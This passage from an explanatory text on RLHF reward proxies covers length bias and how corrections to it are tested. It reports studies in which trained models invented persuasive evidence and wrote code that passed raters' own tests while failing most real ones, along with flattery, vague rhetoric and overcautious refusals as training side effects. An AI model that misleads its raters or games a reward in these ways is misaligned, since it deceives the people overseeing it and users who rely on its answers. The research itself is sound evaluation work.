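Optimization may also make human ratings less reliable as an independent measure of quality. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models of that time. They trained one model, using one of two reward models, to read a long passage, choose between two answers to a question about it, and argue for its choice. They trained another to write programs, using whether the programs passed two simple tests as the reward.

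People who had not taken part in training then judged the results. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and could earn more by judging correctly. The researchers compared these judgments with reliable labels. The last column covers only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
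|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. Raters approved more outputs because they accepted more wrong ones. They did not seem to try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

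Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program failed on the rater's tests, although it passed 58.3% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

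A later attempt to reproduce the reading experiment casts doubt on how far its results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the questions. The reward model never received the passage. When they reran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

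Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the language model and the general reward model. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the new model but the old shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full passage accounted for most of the improvement. But accuracy in that run no longer fell as reward rose, which suggests that the original result also depended on the older model or its way of answering.

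Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say many companies still shorten texts in training, and that their own setup withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. Critics answer that the original paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning these restrictions.

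The critics seem right that the experiment does not show what RLHF does by default. When a model can't find the correct answer and the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, training can teach the model little except persuasion. The experiment still shows what can happen under those conditions, which occur when raters judge work they can't verify.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their improved model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has tested whether raters find those wrong answers more convincing than before. Chandna and colleagues also did not rerun the programming experiment, although they found that about a third of its problem descriptions were cut short.

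Both sides imply that at least some of an evaluator's fresh labels should come from people who have the time and source material to check the answer.

### Satisfaction and style in newer models

Later work has also found that approval can rise while honesty falls. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared an assistant before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On questions about politics, vague qualifiers became about 10% more common and empty rhetoric about 6%. Unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements each increased by about 4%. Responses got worse in these respects, but the gain in satisfaction may partly reflect real improvements in others.

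The closest evidence for a current commercial model comes from changing its instructions, not its training. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini one persona that had to put accuracy above agreement and another that had to agree with the user even if that meant being inaccurate. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% with the accurate persona, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% with the agreeable persona.

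About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one version or used it for feedback on emails. They found the accurate persona less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the most agreeable persona higher than the model without instructions. Their ratings therefore gave no reason to prefer a version with 59.6% accuracy to one with 8.7%. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on separate questions, so the participants did not necessarily approve of wrong answers. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

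A single phrase can also become so common that readers dislike it. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted uses of "rather than" in research papers on language processing. The rate rose from 0.13 per thousand words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. They also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. For papers from 2019, GPT-4o used the phrase 0.08 times per thousand words, GPT-5.6-sol 1.62 and GPT-6-sol 1.98, compared with 0.11 in the originals.

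Two of the researchers labeled examples without knowing where they came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses. At that rate, a 7,500-word paper has slightly more than a 50% chance of containing at least one annoying use, if the uses are independent. Each researcher did find an annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers. However, the two rarely agreed on which uses were annoying, and they had expected the newer ones to bother them more.

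Zamaraeva and colleagues found that both open reward models and the raters in public preference datasets favored responses with the phrase. They conjecture that a rater who compares two responses may credit the phrase for its precision but never experiences the downside of reading it again and again. If so, a feature could be harmless or even useful at its natural frequency and harmful at a higher one.

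One result counts against preference training as a general explanation. In Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose training stages researchers can compare, the phrase was no more common after preference training than before. The developers of the commercial models have not released the data needed for the same test.

### Which results show a fall in quality

| Study | Measure of quality | Result |
|---|---|---|
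| Singhal and colleagues | Preferences of model judges | Quality rose, but the judges saw no advantage over training on length alone. |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Score on a chat benchmark | Quality rose, and doubling the length was unnecessary. |
| Wen and colleagues | Correct answers and programs | Quality hardly changed while approval rose. |
| Chandna and colleagues | Correct answers | Quality rose once the model and the reward model could see the passage. |
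| *Machine Bullshit* | Vague, empty, misleading or unverified statements | These aspects of quality got worse, with no measure of overall quality. |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Model judges without a checklist | Overall quality fell. |
| Sahoo and Shenk | Correct answers in the required form | Quality fell, possibly because of the token limit. |

Quality fell most clearly in two cases where the reward left out something essential. Sahoo and Shenk's reward ignored correctness, and Mahmoud and colleagues' checklists mostly rewarded responses for including things. In the experiments with reward models trained on general preferences, quality usually rose or stayed about the same. The larger risk there is that an evaluator overestimates the improvement.

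Whether training appears to improve a model can also depend on the measure. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical models on HealthBench, which grades responses by checklist. When GPT-4o-mini graded the responses during training, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, the score rose until the end of training, but even then, judges without a checklist preferred the original model.

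None of these studies compared its results with a forecast based on natural responses, so they cannot show whether the benign outcome occurred or whether a shortfall was larger than ordinary regressional error would produce.

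## Correcting for a feature and testing the correction

If the earlier checks show that length distorts a proxy, an evaluator can adjust the scores, change the reward used in training, or collect different preference data. Each correction is meant to remove the credit given for length itself while keeping the credit given for content. This is difficult because a response's length depends partly on its content. A correction that works on existing responses can also fail on the responses that optimization produces.

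### Adjusting comparisons between models

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with baseline answers on 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the model's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the designers randomized the order of the answers but did not at first correct for length, because people had shown similar biases in the data the designers analyzed. They had meant AlpacaEval as a development tool, and the problem with this choice became apparent once people used it as a leaderboard.

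The length-controlled version fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. It then calculates what the win rate would be if that difference were zero.

Chatbot Arena applies a similar correction to its users' votes. For models A and B, the regression is

log-odds that A beats B = a_A − a_B + g × d,

where d is the difference in length between the two answers, g is the effect of length on votes, and a_A and a_B are the models' strengths at equal length. The ranking uses only the strengths. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, which is odds of 1.5. If the regression estimates that A's extra length multiplies its odds by 1.8, the corrected odds are 1.5/1.8 = 0.83. A's corrected win rate is therefore 45%, and B ranks higher.

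LMSYS (2024), which then ran Arena, corrected its rankings for response length and the number of headers, bold passages and list items. After the correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with ChatGPT-4o for first place on hard prompts, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. Arena reports that length had by far the largest effect of the four features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another ranking based on users' votes, which corrects for length, formatting and loading time. These methods can change, so Arena rankings from different dates may not be directly comparable. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records new versions.

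Both corrections treat the association between length and preference as an effect of length. If a common cause such as knowledge makes responses both longer and more preferred, the corrections also remove some of the credit for that knowledge. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which extends the method to emotional tone, acknowledges the same weakness. Its analysis is observational, and a positive tone may accompany better answers.

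The correction can also leave some of the bias in place. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the response length requested. Some of that range may reflect real differences in quality, but a gap of a few points between two systems could come from length alone.

### Taking length out of the reward

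Developers have to change the reward to change how a model writes, because correcting a ranking leaves the model as it was. The simplest change is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per token. Huang and colleagues (2025) instead fit a smooth curve of reward against length and subtract it from the scores. ODIN, a method by Chen and colleagues (2024), gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes one to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and the developer then discards the length-correlated output.

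All three can remove useful information, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let C be the amount of useful content in a response, W its wordiness and D its correctness. Assume they are independent and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Length is C + W and quality is C + D. A reward model scores each response as C + D + 0.5W, so its only fault is that wordiness raises the score.

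A regression of this score on length gives a slope of 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 × length leaves

0.25C + D − 0.25W.

The corrected score has no correlation with length, but it gives content only a quarter of the original credit and now penalizes wordiness. For two randomly chosen responses, the original score ranks the better one higher 89% of the time, and the corrected score does so only 81% of the time. The regression removed too much because it did not separate content from wordiness. Subtracting 0.3 × length, or 40% of the estimated effect, raises accuracy to 92%. A partial correction can therefore be more accurate than full correction or none, although the best amount depends on how much of the length is content.

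### When length should count

Real reward models show the same loss. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the WebGPT preferences, comparing an uncorrected model with two that used corrections to try to remove the effect of length entirely. The corrections were ODIN and a method Singhal and colleagues had used, which balances the training data so that longer and shorter responses win equally often.

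Their own adaptive method also has a quality output and a length output, but it keeps both. A third output reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

reward = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score.

The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the human label.

| Reward model | All pairs | Rater preferred the longer response | Rater preferred the shorter response |
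|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 81% | 36% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 56% | 63% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 55% | 61% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 70% | 53% |

The two full corrections raised accuracy when raters had preferred the shorter response but lowered it more when they had preferred the longer one. Going by the figures, raters preferred the longer response in about six of ten test pairs, so always choosing it would have matched about as many labels as either full correction. Some of the lost accuracy may be harmless, because a reward model without the raters' bias toward length will agree with them less often.

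Bu and colleagues then trained a language model against each of the four reward models and had GPT-4o compare the responses with those of the model trained on the uncorrected reward. That model's responses averaged 261 tokens. The adaptive version averaged 228 tokens, winning 37% of comparisons and losing 28%. ODIN averaged 206 tokens, winning 28% and losing 31%. The balanced version averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before this training, and won 25% and lost 45%.

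The adaptive method was less accurate than the uncorrected reward model on Stack's technical questions (59.1% versus 60.7%) and with Llama 3 8B or Vicuna 13B as the base model, but it beat both full corrections in all of these tests. Bu and colleagues also classify a prompt as "length-sensitive" by whether the rater chose the longer response, which nobody knows in advance for a new prompt.

Their examples suggest that it is more practical to group prompts by the kind of answer they call for. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old may need a longer answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy needs a fact. An evaluator can use expert labels to estimate the within-prompt slope of quality against length in each group, and give credit for length only where the slope is clearly positive.

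Length can also be part of the task. If a user asks for at most 150 words, a 300-word answer is worse because of its length, and a reward model that ignores length can't detect this. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, therefore argue that forcing a reward model to separate quality from length is not always reasonable. They give the reward model the same response under two prompts, one of which adds a length limit. If the response breaks the limit, they train the model to score it lower under that prompt. Because the response doesn't change, the model can't learn that long responses are better or worse in general.

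### Pairs that separate content from length

Another approach is to change the preference data so that length no longer predicts the label. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) create two kinds of rewritten response. Some keep the content and change the length, for instance by adding filler or cutting repetition. Others keep the length and change the content, such as by removing details or replacing facts.

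The experimenters first use the rewrites to find biased judgments. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. They make several versions of A and B with the same content but different lengths and repeat the comparison. If more than half of the new comparisons reverse the original preference, they treat the pair as length-biased. They then shorten A to B's length and train the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also train it to prefer each original response to a version with the same length but worse content.

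Like the rewriting test, the method depends on rewrites that change length without changing content. If shortening A drops a useful detail, the reward model will learn to prefer B for the wrong reason, so Kim and colleagues use a classifier to filter out rewrites that change the meaning. Responses of equal length can still differ in confidence or formatting, so their assumption that any preference between such responses reflects content is too strong. Lamparth and colleagues report that in one test with a 3-billion-parameter language model, the method raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 19% to 37% with shorter answers, but they note that the result has no margin of error.

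Rewritten pairs can also test other corrections. In the data that Cai and colleagues used, the preferred response was the longer one in 59.8% of test pairs, so a reward model could score nearly 60% by always choosing the longer response. They had GPT-4o rewrite every pair twice, so that the preferred response was shorter in one version and longer in the other. Always choosing the longer response would score 50% on these rewritten pairs. Most of the uncorrected reward models scored no more than 60% on them.

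They also replaced each prompt with one from a different pair. The reward models still preferred the same response in more than 85% of cases, and their accuracy hardly changed. Some agreement is expected, because how well a response is written doesn't depend on the question. But a reward model that performs equally well with the wrong question can't be measuring whether the response answers the right one.

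### Fresh labels on optimized responses

The corrections so far require the evaluator to name the feature in advance. Collecting new preference labels on optimized responses avoids this requirement, because raters can object to anything they notice. If training has replaced padding with false certainty, a rater who checks the facts will mark those responses down, and a reward model trained on the labels can learn to do the same.

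Wolf and colleagues found that repeated relabelling can also delay the point where quality starts to fall. This depends on raters judging the new responses better than the old reward model did. If raters like length for its own sake, the new labels will restore the bias, and if they are too hurried to check the answers, the labels may favour persuasive errors.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

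Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when training removes the reward for one feature, length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a modern reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8.

They then had the models answer 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and state the probability that each answer was correct. A judge model compared the answers with the known correct ones. The researchers also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

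| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but it also made the model less accurate on open questions and more confident in its answers. Training without the penalty caused neither change. An evaluator who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both changes and approved the penalty.

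When a correction removes the reward for one feature, training can shift toward another feature that the reward model also overrates. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Other researchers have found that reward models give higher scores to more confident responses and can score a confident wrong answer above a cautious correct one. Cautious wording also adds length, so a length penalty further increases the incentive to drop it.

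This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, of which 0.15 came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model rewarded confidence more strongly in the trained model's responses. The penalty may have damaged open-ended answers in some other way. The size of the damage is also uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the changes in accuracy and confidence at λ = 4 could be due to chance. The experiment used one small language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

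A length penalty may also have different side effects in other models. Miao and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with one still got worse late in training, this time through overcautious refusals, though they showed this only with examples. A length penalty could also favor flattery. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses endorsing the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for model and prompt. In their training experiment, however, they found no clear change in how often the model gave in when a user questioned its answer.

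### Why the original evaluation data cannot settle the matter

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of existing responses. They check that the corrected reward no longer depends on length and still agrees with the preference labels. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set.

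Their proof uses three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. The proxy is the sum of all three. The features are unrelated in the evaluation data, so the correction subtracts length and leaves confidence plus quality. The correction appears to work well on these data, because the corrected proxy is unrelated to length and its correlation with quality has risen from 0.58 to 0.71.

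The result of training depends on how the features are correlated in the starting model's own responses, and these correlations may differ from those in the evaluation data. Suppose the features are normally distributed in those responses and the KL penalty has strength 1. Compared with training on the original proxy, training on the corrected one lowers average length by one standard deviation and changes the average of every other feature by the negative of its correlation with length, also in standard deviations. If the starting model's longer responses tend to be better, removing the reward for length therefore lowers quality.

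| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence also shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Confidence shifts and quality falls |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows have the same evaluation data, original proxy and corrected proxy, so any score computed from them is also the same, although quality improves in two rows and falls in the other two. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in an untargeted feature as a shift, including a decrease. If longer responses were less confident, perhaps because caution took more words, the first correlation would be negative and confidence would rise.

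The proof depends on the evaluation data differing from the starting model's responses. If the evaluation data are the starting model's responses, and the developer knows the strength of the KL penalty, β, they can estimate the result of training by weighting each response by exp(reward/β). This estimate is unreliable when training makes rare responses common, because it depends on very few examples.

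Ranking accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but in RLHF it has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. A correction that also shrinks the scores can therefore seem to make training safer only because the model has stayed closer to its starting point.

Measuring the optimized models removes the ambiguity. The developer trains one model with the original proxy and one with the corrected proxy, then compares their quality and their other features. Lamparth and colleagues state in a second theorem that this comparison is enough to tell the outcomes apart. The theorem follows almost directly from their definitions of the outcomes, and it assumes that the developer can measure true quality and has listed every feature that matters. In practice, the test can rule out a shift only among the features that the developer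 measured.

A developer can still use scores on the original data to discard poor reward models, but not to approve a correction. Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, tested ten reward models and found that accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning.

### Re-tests of published corrections

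Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections, the curve by Huang and colleagues and a method by Fein and colleagues, on five reward models. The Fein method finds a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long from short responses and removes it. For each prompt, Lamparth and colleagues drew 64 responses from a small Llama model and kept the one that each reward model scored highest.

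On AlpacaEval prompts, the curve reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. The average strength of the within-prompt correlation, which matters for best-of-n, rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. This correlation was now negative for four of the five reward models, so they favored shorter responses to the same prompt. The correction significantly raised the length-controlled win rate of the selected responses for two reward models, significantly lowered it for two, and made no clear difference for one.

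Fein and colleagues' method brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero in all five reward models. It raised the win rate to between 51.5% and 54.4% for four of them and lowered it to 46.2% for the fifth. On school mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of the oldest reward model's choices from 32.8% to 36.4% and barely affected the others. The curve caused the largest loss on these problems, cutting one reward model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

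These re-tests are a good reason to check each reward model separately, but they don't show that either method is generally bad. Most of the differences are small, and the length-controlled win rate still depends somewhat on length. The researchers used the curve at its standard strength, without tuning it for each reward model. Lamparth and Fein also helped develop the method that did better. The researchers didn't measure confidence or other features of the selected responses, so the losses could come from overcorrection or substitution.

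Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough evidence to show that its correction worked without shifting the bias to another feature. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the re-tests above. Twelve reported better results after optimization but did not measure enough other features. The other thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on optimized responses.

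The survey shows a gap in testing, which doesn't mean the 30 corrections failed. Its standard is demanding, because a work must track every other feature it lists as irrelevant. Many works also reported no margin of error, so the survey judged them only by the direction of the change. Still, none of the 30 works measured stated confidence, the feature that changed in the length-penalty experiment, on optimized responses.

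### A checklist for testing a correction

An evaluator can adapt the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues as follows:

- Measure how the corrected proxy depends on length within each prompt, since a pooled correlation near zero can hide a strong one.
- Try the correction at several strengths, including none. If a partial correction improves quality and the full one does not, the full one was too strong. If no strength improves quality, the correction is removing useful information.
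- Optimize against each version in the way you plan to use it, with the same starting model and the same number of draws or KL penalty.
- Have experts mark the resulting responses without knowing which version produced them.
- On the same responses, measure features that the correction did not target, including stated confidence, agreement with the user, refusals and formatting.
- Compare the standard deviation of the proxy scores before and after the correction, to see whether it has changed the effective strength of the KL penalty.
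- Repeat the test with a second starting model from a different family.
- Confirm the chosen version on new prompts, because the best of several versions will partly owe its result to chance.

### Deciding whether to use the feature

The evaluator can now decide whether the proxy should keep giving credit for the feature. Only differences larger than the margin of error should count.

| Result | Decision |
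|---|---|
| The feature has no positive relation to quality within prompts, or a proxy without it does at least as well at the planned strength of optimization. | Drop the feature. |
| The feature adds to quality under weak selection, but quality stalls or falls before the planned strength, or another feature gets worse. | Use it only for selection, up to the last step at which quality clearly rose and nothing else got worse. |
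| Quality is still rising at the planned strength, no other measured feature has got worse, and removing the feature lowers quality. | Keep the feature, and test again if the model, the prompts or the strength of optimization changes. |

If a feature adds nothing, the evaluator should drop it, because it can still fail under stronger optimization. The evaluator should decide separately for each use, since a feature that is safe for best-of-16 may be unsafe for training.

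Suppose a software company wants to improve a model's answers to customers, using either best-of-64 or training with a reward model that favors length. For 300 customer questions, experts mark the selected answers out of ten. Unselected answers average 6.0, with a standard deviation of 1 point among answers to the same question. The reward model's scores correlate at 0.5 with the marks within a question, which gives the forecast in the table. The company tests the reward model with all of its credit for length, with half of it and with none.

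| Answers drawn | Forecast with full credit | Measured with full credit | Measured with half credit | Measured with no credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 6.7 |

With 300 answers in each group, a difference of more than about 0.16 points is unlikely to be due to chance. With full credit for length, quality is lower at 64 draws than at 16, so the company could use that version only up to 16 draws. Removing all the credit prevents this drop, but quality at 64 draws is then 0.4 points lower than with half credit, so length carries useful information. With half credit, quality is still rising at 64 draws, and that version averages 7.0 on 300 new questions.

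The experts also count confident factual errors. These appear in 12% of unselected answers and 11% of answers selected from 64 using half credit for length, so selection has not made them more common. The company then trains the model with the same half-credit reward. Average length barely changes and the mark rises to 6.6, but 22% of the answers now contain a confident error. Under the rule, the company can use half credit to choose among up to 64 answers, but not to train the model.
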